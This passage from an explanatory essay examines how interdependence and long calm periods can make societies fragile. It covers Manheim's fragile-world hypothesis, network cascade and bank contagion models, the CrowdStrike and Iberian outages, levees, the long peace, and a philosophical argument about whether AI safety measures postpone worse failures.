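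A partial map is more realistic. Bostrom allows that the balls may differ in texture, so that people can get some idea of a ball's colour before they draw it. For example, people can see that cheaper ways of enriching uranium would help bomb-makers without surveying all of physics. But a map of dangers is also useful to attackers. The weapons designer Ted Taylor remarked in an interview that a crude nuclear bomb could be very simple. He left out the details, but a physicist who read the interview went on to work out a design. Nielsen says that, as a scientist, he is strongly tempted to prove that recipes for ruin exist, but he thinks scientists ought to resist the temptation.

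## Fragility that comes from interdependent systems

Manheim adds to Bostrom's list the possibility that people draw only white and grey balls from the urn and civilisation still collapses, because the inventions have come to depend on one another. A complete catalogue of dangerous inventions would not reveal this danger, and banning any one invention would not have prevented the collapse.

Manheim's main example is farming. An efficient farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. A farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour, because the neighbour had rarely suffered the same misfortune. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a maize grower may be unable to irrigate, and a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is in stock. Each of these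 technologies was probably worth adopting, and Manheim doesn't think the risk is critical yet.

His claim that a shock large enough for complete collapse eventually becomes almost certain is less bold given his assumption that technological development continues indefinitely. Over unlimited time, any risk that stays above some fixed level becomes nearly certain. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent over 5,000. His bolder claim is that fragility keeps growing. This is clearer in an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), where ever-smaller shocks become increasingly likely to cause complete collapse. The EA Forum entry *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* also describes a weaker version, in which collapse is not inevitable but might matter as much as extinction, partly because rebuilding an advanced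 society even once would be very difficult.

### What has to be true for a collapse

Manheim assumes that new technology keeps sacrificing resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as food, communication or transport. He also assumes that resources never become so abundant that spare capacity costs almost nothing, and that weaknesses stay hard enough to find that some failures surprise everyone. He accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of these assumptions is false.

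The assumption about hidden weaknesses matters most. Engineers design systems to tolerate the faults they expect and save money by removing whatever those faults don't require, which leaves little margin for unexpected faults. Manheim contrasts this with ecosystems, where several species can do the same job and a disease that kills one may spare the others. In technology, the backup is usually a near-copy of the original. Programmers learn to replace duplicated code with a single shared function, which makes mistakes rarer but spreads each remaining mistake to every program that uses the function. If weaknesses became easy to find, engineers could protect against each one specifically, and the trend toward fragility might reverse.

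Fragile systems could fail again and again without bringing civilisation down. For that, Manheim thinks three further conditions are necessary:

1. People cannot go back to simpler systems.
2. Failures are so rare that engineers can build systems far too complex to maintain or replace before one occurs.
3. Failures spread from one system to another, or strike many systems together because they all depend on the same thing.

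He has some evidence for each. Farmers scrap their old equipment, and old techniques disappear when the workers who know them leave. An old operating system often won't run on new hardware, and the factories that made the old hardware no longer exist. Serious software flaws can go unnoticed for years, so by the time one causes a failure, society may be four or five steps past the last safe design. As for shared dependence, after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Researchers who studied companies in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 or 13 per cent of the companies' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

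The 2018 draft also describes a hypothetical network that could not restart after a complete shutdown. The software that sends data needs a second program to find the route, and that program needs the first in order to start. Engineers added this circular dependence while the network was running, so nobody noticed it. To restore the network, they would have to mail copies of an older version of the software to every site, which would work only if the postal service did not itself rely on the network.

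These examples show that each condition is sometimes met. A collapse requires all three in systems that people cannot live without, which is much rarer. "Cannot go back" also usually means that going back would be slow and expensive. Whether a slow return is good enough depends on how long people can manage in the meantime.

### Why companies buy too little resilience

Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of a failure that would cost it 10 million dollars and cost everyone else another 90 million. Preventing the failure would cost the company 2 million and save it only 1 million on average, so the company would lose money by doing it, even though prevention would save society as a whole an average of 10 million.

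Manheim expects this to happen throughout the economy, because a company can lose only what it has, however much damage its failure does to others. He regards systemic resilience as a public good, which markets tend to undersupply because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. As in Bostrom's example of climate change, everyone adds a little to a shared danger.

This is a good argument that there is too little resilience, but not that resilience will keep declining. Governments pay for some public goods and make companies pay for others, for example by requiring banks to hold capital. Fragility grows only if dependence grows faster than these protections.

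### The arithmetic of essential parts

The simplest model in Manheim's paper is a system that stops when any one of its parts stops. If part *i* has a yearly failure rate *F*ᵢ and the parts fail independently, the yearly risk follows in the same way as the risk from many potential attackers:

1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply together for every part". With ten parts that each fail 1 per cent of the time, the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. With a hundred parts, it is 63 per cent, although no part has become less reliable.

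Backups can remove nearly all of this risk if they fail independently of the parts they replace. If a part and its backup each fail 1 per cent of the time, the chance of losing both is then one in 10,000. But some events disable both, such as a flood that reaches a main generator and a spare in the same basement. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of the part's failures also disable the backup, the chance of losing both rises to 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 11 in 10,000.

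| Arrangement of 100 essential parts | Risk of system failure in a year |
|---|---|
| No backups | 63% |
| Backups that fail independently | 1% |
| Backups, with a tenth of failures disabling both | 10% |

More reliable backups would hardly help in the last case. Even if they never failed on their own, the risk would still be 9.5 per cent, and a third generator in the same basement would make no difference. A different kind of backup would help, such as paper records for a hospital whose computers have failed.

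Shared causes also change the size of failures. Imagine a hundred companies that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. On average one fails each year, and if they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. Now suppose they all depend on one supplier and fail only when it does, and the supplier has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. The average is still one company failure a year, but an average century has 99 years with no failures and one in which every company fails. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures in a year, average harm is about fifty times higher with the shared supplier, even though the average number of failures is the same.

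### Abrupt collapse in interdependent networks

The formula leaves out how failures travel between systems. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this with two networks, which one can think of as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the same station. Random links connect the stations to one another, and a different set of random links connects the computers. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the one large cluster that spans its network. The cascade then proceeds as follows:

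1. An accident destroys some of the stations at random.
2. The computers that depended on them stop.
3. The loss of stations cuts others off from the large cluster. These stop too, and so do their computers.
4. The computers have different links, so their losses isolate a different set of computers, whose stations then stop.
5. The failures go back and forth until no more stations or computers become isolated.

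Let *p* be the fraction of stations that survive the accident, *k* the average number of links per station or computer, and *P* the fraction of each network still working at the end. In a large random network, the chance that a given station has no link to the working cluster is e^(−*kP*). A station in a single network works if it survived the accident and has at least one such link, so

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

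With two interdependent networks, its partner needs a link too. When both networks have the same average number of links, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The square is what makes the collapse abrupt. When *P* is small, the expression in brackets is roughly *kP*. In a single network, even a tiny working cluster can sustain itself as long as *pk* is greater than 1, so the cluster can shrink gradually to nothing. In the interdependent pair, the right-hand side is roughly *pk*²*P*², which is less than *P* when *P* is small enough. A small cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, and the working part of the network has to drop from a substantial size straight to zero. This happens when *p* falls below 2.4554/*k*. For an average of four links, the equations give:

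| Stations destroyed | Still working in a single network | Still working in an interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

Someone who watched the pair of networks lose 38 per cent of its stations would have little warning of what losing one more per cent would do. If stations have only 2.5 links on average, the pair collapses after losing less than 2 per cent of them. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) note in an earlier draft of the paper that a single random network holds together as long as its stations average more than one link, whereas the pair needs an average of about 2.46 even before an accident.

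A few stations with very many links make a single network sturdier, because random accidents usually miss them. When two networks depend on each other, these stations become a weakness, because a well-connected station may rely on a poorly connected computer. A network with a few highly connected stations also has more stations with very few links than a more even network with the same average number of links.

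How abruptly the networks collapse depends on how much they rely on each other. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only some stations and computers depend on a partner, and found that weaker dependence turns the sudden collapse into a gradual decline. When every part of one network depended on the other, and both had the same average number of links, the decline became gradual once fewer than about a fifth of the other network's parts depended on it in return. Giving most control computers their own power supply may therefore be enough to prevent a sudden collapse. But this result assumes random links, and real infrastructure is spread across a map. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports that on a square grid, where links join only neighbours, any amount of dependence makes the collapse abrupt. A single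 grid breaks up after losing about 41 per cent of its points, and a fully interdependent pair after losing about 17 per cent.

### Whether real power grids behave this way

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrate their model with the blackout that hit much of Italy on 28 September 2003. They placed the power network on a map, connected each internet server to the nearest power station, and showed how losing one station could set off a cascade of failures in both networks. In their account of the actual blackout, power station shutdowns caused failures in the communication network, which shut down more stations.

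Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, dispute that grids fail this way. When a power line fails, its current moves to every parallel route, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Grid operators mostly use their own communication networks, which have batteries, and a station that loses its computer usually keeps running, though it can't be controlled remotely. According to Korkali and colleagues, communication failures in Italy slowed the restoration of power rather than spreading the blackout.

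They built a model of a power grid with these features, based on data from Poland, and tried three assumptions about how power and communications depend on each other. If a station fails whenever its computer does, more links between the networks make blackouts worse, as in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues. If the computers never lose power, more links make the grid steadily more robust, because operators can see trouble and reduce demand before it spreads. More links also helped under the intermediate assumption, that a computer's chance of failing equals the share of local demand that has lost power.

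The Polish grid in this study has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, so each node connects to about 2.4 lines on average. By the formula of Buldyrev and colleagues, two random networks that sparse could not hold together if each depended completely on the other, even if nothing had failed first. Real grids are not random and do not depend completely on another network, so the formula is a poor guide to how close they are to collapse. It does show how a sudden collapse could happen, but its most important assumption is complete dependence, which engineers can often prevent by installing a backup battery.

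### Banks that share small losses and spread large ones

In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed that when banks lend to one another, the same connections can absorb small shocks and spread large ones.

Each bank in the model earns *a* in a normal year and must pay *v* to its depositors and other senior creditors before it pays other banks. That leaves *a* − *v* to spare. The banks also owe one another large sums. If one bank suffers a loss too large to cover, it pays the others less than it owes them, and they may then fail too. Together, the *n* banks can spare *n*(*a* − *v*), which is the threshold between a small shock and a large one.

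If ten banks each earn 105 and owe their depositors 100, each has 5 to spare, and the threshold is their total of 50. If one bank loses 38, it is 33 short after using its own 5. When it has borrowed equally from the other nine, each of them loses less than 4 and none fails. When the banks form a ring, each borrowing from only one other, a single creditor loses the whole 33. That creditor absorbs 5 and passes on 28, the next bank passes on 23, and so on, until seven banks have failed, including the first.

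Now suppose that the loss is 60. The ten banks together have only 50 to spare. If each has lent to all the others, all ten fail, and depositors at the first bank lose the remaining 10. Two separate groups of five would do better, because only the five banks in the affected group would fail. Depositors there would bear more of the loss.

| Pattern of lending | Banks that fail after a loss of 38 | Banks that fail after a loss of 60 |
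|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

Neither full connection nor separation is always safer. If only the average number of failed banks matters, full connection is better in this example unless losses of 60 make up more than 44 per cent of all losses. If the failure of all ten banks would be as bad as a thousand single failures, separation becomes better once losses of 60 make up 0.4 per cent of all losses. The case for less connected systems therefore depends on total collapse being far worse than the same number of single failures, as it would be if nobody were left to help with recovery.

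The number of simultaneous shocks matters as much as their size. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when two shocks hit at once, the threshold for each is half as high. In the example, a loss of 30 at one bank in the fully connected system would bring down only that bank, but simultaneous losses of 30 at two banks would bring down all ten.

The change is sudden because a bank pays its debts in full for as long as it can, so its creditors notice nothing until it can't. If banks can raise cash by selling part of their investments at a reasonable price, the change is more gradual. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their result with models in which each company passes on a fixed proportion of its gains and losses. In those models, good and bad shocks cancel out, and a ring is as stable as any other network whose members all have equally strong connections. A supply chain behaves more like the bank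 model when a missing part stops the production line than when the factory can produce a little less.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Falcon, its program for protecting Windows computers from attack. The file made Falcon try to read a 21st input when it had received only 20. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but Falcon's customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

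This was a common-cause failure, in which the computers failed together because they had all received the same file. A company whose backup machines also ran Falcon could lose those too. The network models explain little here, because the failure did not cascade from one machine to another. Failures did spread further inside some organisations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up, while its main competitors recovered faster from the same fault.

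CrowdStrike had a corrected file almost at once, but recovery was slow because computers that crashed on starting often couldn't download it. Technicians had to go to many of the machines, start them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. The problem resembles that of Manheim's network that nobody can restart, except that the technicians could still telephone one another, drive to the office and look up instructions online. Ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were connected again.

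The aftermath also fits the argument about public goods. Delta put its losses at 500 million dollars. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. If they are right, CrowdStrike had far less reason than its customers to prevent the failure. Even so, the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at 5.4 billion dollars, only about 0.02 per cent of annual US output.

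### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people, lost power. The voltage in the Spanish grid had risen too high, and the power plants that should have held it down did not do enough. Safety equipment then disconnected some generators to protect them from damage. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators. The grid collapsed within half a minute of the first large losses of generation. European grid experts who investigated called it the first blackout of its kind, which supports Manheim's assumption that some weaknesses stay hidden until they cause a failure.

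Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, this was a cascade. It was also what Arnscheidt and colleagues call a destabilising feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. The cascade took place inside the power grid and did not need two networks to bring each other down. Telephone and internet services failed afterwards, many only when their batteries ran out. Trains stopped, traffic lights went out, and shops could not take card payments. Hospitals kept working on generators. Several people died from causes connected with the outage, including fumes from a generator in a home.

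The lines to France disconnected automatically within seconds, and apart from a brief disturbance near the border, the rest of Europe kept its power. Operators then rebuilt the grid using lines from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside electricity. Portugal had its grid back shortly after midnight and Spain by about four in the morning.

In the bank model, connections stay in place throughout the crisis, so a system can either share small losses or contain large ones. Grid operators can do both, because they can cut a connection when the shock is too large and restore it when they need help. This works only if something cuts the connection quickly enough. Customers had no chance to block CrowdStrike's file, because Falcon installed it automatically.

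### Substitutes, fault tolerance and the distance to global collapse

Economists would object that the calculation based on essential parts leaves out how people respond when something fails. When the pigment factory closed in 2011, buyers could not get cars in certain colours, but they could still buy cars in others. A high price gives people a reason to find another supplier, repair an old machine or do without. If people can replace half of a system's hundred parts before their absence does any harm, the yearly risk falls from 63 per cent to 39 per cent, and if they can replace 99, it falls to 1 per cent.

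Manheim replies that markets are consolidating, so there are fewer alternatives. Large size and complexity can also spread risk rather than reduce it, as they did in banking in 2007. His example is a brief outage of Salesforce's customer-management software in 2019, which interrupted sales in many industries at once. That outage is weak evidence for his conclusion, because companies can wait a few hours to make a sale. A stronger reason to doubt that markets will provide substitutes is that substitutes take time to arrive, and a city with three days of food can't wait three months for a new supplier.

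The internet is a counterexample to the claim that complexity brings fragility, because it is enormously complex and yet data can usually take another route when part of it fails. Manheim accepts that modern computer networks are not fragile, but says this is because engineers designed them to be resilient, and that people should not expect resilience where nobody has designed it. He adds that this design protects against the faults its engineers anticipated. The CrowdStrike outage is consistent with both points, since the internet kept carrying data while the computers attached to it crashed. But the internet also shows that a technology can grow for decades without becoming steadily more fragile, and Manheim's hypothesis holds only if critical systems cannot do the same. If many organisations came to rely on a few AI models, they would share the models' flaws, much as Falcon's customers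 shared a faulty file.

The most serious objection is that even large local failures are much less severe than global collapse. The Iberian blackout affected less than 1 per cent of humanity for less than a day. Arnscheidt and colleagues use about 800 million deaths as a rough anchor for a global catastrophe. To approach that number, an infrastructure failure would have to cover much of the world at once and outlast people's stores of food, fuel and medicine. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe research on how this might begin, through a process called synchronous failure. Human activity grows in scale while the world becomes more connected and less diverse. Slowly building pressures, simultaneous stresses and spreading failures can then combine into a single crisis. This research explains why failures might coincide, but it does not give a probability.

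Past recoveries are only partly reassuring, because both outages left most of the world unaffected. Technicians repairing computers had working telephones, and Spain had neighbours with electricity. If all of Europe had lost power, its engineers would have had to restart the grid using hydroelectric plants and other generators that can start without outside power. They plan for this but have never had to do it on that scale.

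Manheim doubts that a breakdown of infrastructure would directly kill everyone. In the 2018 draft, he thinks that even after a near-complete collapse of food supplies, some self-sufficient group with enough genetic diversity to found a future society would probably survive. He worries more about what people would do as supplies ran short. In a highly connected world, he argues, such groups would find it hard to stay hidden, and others would take great risks to seize what they had. The fighting could then destroy more than the original failure did. This is a claim about how people behave in a disaster, and network theory offers no support for it.

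## Whether a long calm makes a society more fragile

If calm makes a society fragile, a long record of stability is a warning. In Holling's example of African pastures, steady grazing let the drought-resistant grasses decline. The argument applies to societies only if something dangerous builds up while nothing seems to be going wrong. Writers have suggested debt, houses on flood plains, political grievances and technical complexity, among other things.

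### Debt in quiet markets

The economist Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, argued that long prosperity turns a stable economy into an unstable one. He sorted borrowers by what their income can cover. Suppose that a company owes 5 million dollars in interest this year and must also repay 10 million of the loan. With an income of 20 million it can pay both, which Minsky calls hedge finance. With 8 million it can pay the interest but has to borrow again to repay the loan, which is speculative finance. With 3 million it can't even pay the interest, so it has to sell assets or go further into debt. Minsky calls this Ponzi finance. An economy then becomes unstable in the following way:

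1. In good times most borrowers pay what they owe, so borrowers and lenders grow more confident.
2. Banks make their profits by lending and keep inventing new ways to do it. Speculative and Ponzi borrowers become a larger part of the economy.
3. Interest rates rise, perhaps because the central bank is fighting inflation. If the interest in the example doubles to 10 million, the speculative company becomes a Ponzi company.
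4. Companies that are short of cash sell assets, and the price of those assets collapses.

Minsky thought this could happen without any shock from outside the economy. He also thought that governments had made a collapse like that of 1929–33 much less likely by stepping in to support finance, though this support also tended to cause inflation.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on 60 countries, using records that go back as far as 211 years and include 259 banking crises. They measured how much each country's share prices moved from month to month and compared this volatility with its past trend. The level of volatility did not predict banking crises, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. The effect was largest after five years of low volatility, when each 1 per cent by which volatility fell below its trend went with a 1.01 per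 cent rise in the probability of a crisis.

The long history matters because, as economists writing for the Federal Reserve (2018) warned, anyone can use hindsight to find a measure that would have predicted one known crisis. Danielsson and colleagues also found evidence for the steps between calm and crisis. In data from the 1960s onwards, lending grew too fast after long quiet periods, and in data from the 1980s onwards, financial companies borrowed more relative to their capital. Some of this may be automatic. If a bank limits its risk by capping its holdings multiplied by their volatility, it can double its holdings when volatility halves. When volatility returns to its old level, the bank stands to lose twice as much as before.

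This is the best evidence that calm can cause fragility, but it does not show that calm usually ends in disaster. A typical rich country has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, or in 2.7 per cent of years. Even if a long calm doubled the risk, about 95 per cent of calm years would pass without a crisis beginning. Cheap credit might cause both the calm and the later crisis, without the calm itself adding to the risk.

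### Houses behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off its flood plain. It stops the small floods that used to remind people of the danger, so they build behind it, and a flood that breaks through can then destroy more. This is called the levee effect. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50 per cent compared with areas that had none. The increase had weakened decades later but had not disappeared.

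A levee can reduce average flood damage even if people build more houses behind it. Suppose a river floods 100 houses every ten years, an average of 10 a year. A levee then holds back all but one flood a century, and people build another 50 houses behind it. The average falls to 1.5 houses a year, but the worst flood now reaches 150 houses. The average would return to its original level only if there were 1,000 houses behind the levee. Even if harm grew with the square of the number of houses flooded, the levee would cut average harm by more than three quarters with 150 houses behind it.

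A study of the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi found that the levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year, but that when levees fail, the long-term damage can be far worse than if nobody had built them, according to UC Davis. A levee can therefore be a good investment for a country that can help its flooded towns, but a bad one for a town that would not survive the worst flood.

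Governments can also limit building on floodplains. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* reports that the levee effect is stronger in the central and western United States, and that regulation may gradually have reversed it. But rules can themselves create a false sense of safety. PreventionWeb's *Flood-risk classifications can drive risky development* describes a study of more than 2,300 American counties, in which 24 per cent of development was within 250 metres of a high-risk flood zone. Just outside the zone, builders avoid the insurance and construction rules, though the land may still flood. Towns have always grown up beside rivers, so the flood-zone maps probably explain only part of that figure.

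### Suppressed unrest and unchecked complexity

Soon after the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt, the risk writer Nassim Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth made a more general argument in *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011). When governments suppress small disturbances, they argued, the underlying problems remain but become harder to see, and pressure builds until something sets off a much larger upheaval. They thought it was a mistake to blame intelligence agencies for not foreseeing the event that set off the revolts, because many other events could have done the same in a country under that much pressure. They proposed that governments let small failures happen early, in politics as well as in finance.

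Their examples are countries where the calm ended. Hosni Mubarak ruled Egypt for almost thirty years before he fell, but the Gulf monarchies, which also suppress dissent, survived the same wave of protest. Without a way to tell dangerous calm from ordinary calm in advance, the theory fits any outcome, because a revolution counts as confirmation and continued quiet can be read as pressure still building. Minsky's theory is easier to test because economists can measure debt before a crisis.

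Manheim argues similarly that failures show engineers where a system is fragile, so complexity builds up when failures are rarer. He adds that moderate spending on safety can make this worse, because it prevents many of the failures that would have given warning but doesn't remove the risk of a large one.

Suppose that engineers add one layer of complexity a year, that every failure makes them start again from nothing, and that a failure does harm equal to the square of the number of layers. A failure every five years does 25 units of harm, or 5 a year on average. A failure every twenty years does 400 units, or 20 a year. But if harm is only proportional to the number of layers, the average is 1 unit a year in both cases. Rarer failures increase average harm only if complexity keeps growing until the next failure and harm per failure grows faster than the time between failures. Neither is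 certain in practice. Engineers sometimes simplify a system before it fails, and after most failures they fix the fault and keep the rest of the system.

### Frequent downturns in prehistory

If calm makes societies fragile, societies that suffer frequent setbacks should cope better with the next one. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for this pattern in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as an index of population, since more people leave more remains. They counted a downturn when the index fell significantly below the growth they expected, and found 154, with a median length of 98 years.

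Riris and colleagues scored each downturn in two ways. Resistance is higher the less the index falls. A drop from 100 to 80 scores 0.67, and a drop from 100 to 50 scores 0.33. Resilience, used more narrowly here than elsewhere, is how much of the loss the population had regained by the end of the downturn. Full recovery scores 1 and no recovery scores 0. The median was 0.64, which corresponds to regaining a little over three quarters of the loss. Populations with more frequent downturns scored higher on both measures. Frequency accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent of the variation in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, and the researchers suggest that repeated exposure made them better at recovering. They speculate that survivors learned more about their land and strengthened the networks they used to share knowledge.

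The study's measure of frequency weakens this result. It divides each downturn's place in its region's sequence (first, second and so on) by the downturn's length. A region's fifth downturn therefore counts as 100 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 10 if it lasts 500, although the region's earlier history is the same in both cases. Short downturns may also be shallow simply because they end before the population has fallen far. Some of the correlation may thus come from the length of the downturns rather than from experience the population had gained.

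The study also left out regions with no reported downturns, the ones that would show how a population fares after a very long calm. It supports the view of the ecologists Pausas and Leverkus (2023) that societies learn from setbacks, but it does not show that societies lose the ability to cope when setbacks stop.

### The peace since 1945

The most important calm in modern history is the absence of war between great powers. They have not fought one another directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this peace is part of a long decline in violence. He credited the decline to stronger states, trade, democracy and a growing unwillingness to accept cruelty, but did not claim that the peace was bound to last.

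Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb disputed the trend in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), which covers the wars of the past 2,000 years. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and any ordinary period will probably contain none of them, so an average taken over that period will probably be too low. They found no trend in the time between very large wars. The average wait for a war that kills more than ten million people is over a century, so several decades without one are weak evidence for the trend. If such wars began at random once a century on average, the chance of eighty years without one would be about 45 per cent.

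In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the relative peace since 1945 could be luck, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He built a model in which the chance of war and the distribution of war sizes never change, and used it to generate many artificial histories. Periods as peaceful as the one since 1945 were not unusual in these histories, nor were periods as violent as the one before it. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from luck.

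This does not refute Pinker, because a test that needs another century of data to find a trend cannot rule one out now. Suppose the true rate of very large wars had halved in 1945, from one per century to one every two centuries. The chance of eighty years without one would rise only from 45 to 67 per cent, so eighty such years would multiply the odds that the rate had halved, rather than stayed the same, by only about one and a half. Pinker's case therefore depends mainly on his explanations for the decline and less on the length of the peace.

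A lull is also different from a calm that builds up danger. In Clauset's model, the chance of war is the same after fifty years of peace as after one. If war became more likely the longer peace lasted, very long gaps between wars would be rarer than if the chance were constant. Clauset found that the gaps between all wars fitted a constant chance reasonably well, though there have been too few very large wars to test them separately. The war record is therefore a reason not to trust the calm too much, but it doesn't suggest that the calm is making war more likely.

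### Safety measures that postpone AI failures

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a similar argument about AI, which they describe as a climb to Armageddon. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. Their argument has four premises:

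1. A serious AI failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

They conclude that we should not provide AI safety. They present this as a puzzle, since most people will want to reject the conclusion and must then decide which premise to give up. They don't object to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

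Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even if the two are evenly matched, danger will sometimes get ahead. Others propose limiting the damage from a failure, as a net would for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system has spread. But they doubt that such measures could contain a failure of a very powerful system, and they worry that the measures would encourage people to build one.

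The remaining replies concern what happens after the first failure. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though doing so makes the first attack larger. They reply that we can't be sure the later attacks will happen, and that the destruction of the village might lead people to protect the town. This reply depends on people learning from a smaller disaster, but elsewhere Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could apply the lessons of AI failures quickly enough.

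How much this matters becomes clear from a simple calculation. Suppose that an AI failure would do 1 unit of harm this year, that the harm doubles each year to 512 units in the tenth year, and that the danger then ends. The harm we should expect depends on the yearly chance of failure and on what people do after the first one:

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of any failure in ten years | Expected harm if the first failure makes people stop | Expected harm if people carry on |
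|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | 512 |
| 10% | 65% | 45 | 102 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |

If the first failure makes people stop, moderate safety is worse than very little, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 10 per cent makes the expected harm nine times as large. But very good safety is better than either, because it gives a good chance of getting through the ten years without any failure. They rule this out in their first premise, which is that failure is certain. If people carry on after a failure, more safety is better at every level, because early failures do harm without preventing later harm.

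The argument therefore holds only if safety measures are too weak to prevent failure altogether and people respond decisively to an early failure. Waiting for one would also mean accepting at least 10,000 deaths, because Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least that many. People could learn some of the same lessons with far less harm by deliberately testing systems and investigating minor incidents.

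A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon* objected that the main safety measure people are arguing for is a pause in development. A pause, unlike chalk, keeps the climber where she is. Cappelen and colleagues could agree, since they mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. Their argument is more convincing against measures that make a system just reliable enough for companies to sell it more widely and invest in a more powerful one.

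### When calm builds capacity

Calm also gives people the time and money to prepare. The economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) and found that rich countries have about as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths, partly because wealth pays for stronger buildings and better hospitals. Wealth is easier to accumulate in quiet years. But the same calm can make a household more resilient if it saves, or more fragile if it takes on debt, like Minsky's borrowers.

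Experience matters as well as wealth. In 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed about 500 people in Chile, and a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed at least 100,000 in Haiti. Chile was much richer, but it had also tightened its building rules after many earlier large earthquakes. Haiti's capital had not had a comparable earthquake since 1770.

A public health success can reduce one danger and increase another. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and doctors then stopped vaccinating the public, so most people alive today would have no immunity if the disease returned. Almost nobody would give up eradication to avoid that risk. Small outbreaks can teach people how to handle large ones. In 2015 an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea. The country then changed its rules so laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it was testing widely for Covid-19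 within weeks of its first case.

Aviation is the clearest counterexample to the claim that fewer failures must lead to worse ones. As flying became safer, people flew far more often and in larger aircraft, which the levee effect would suggest. Airlines carry roughly ten times as many passengers as in the early 1970s, yet far fewer people die in crashes each year. Investigators publish the causes of accidents, and American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. Engineers and regulators can learn from thousands of small errors without waiting for a crash. Banks before a crisis and residents behind a levee have much less to learn from, because borrowers are still repaying their loans and the land hasn't flooded.

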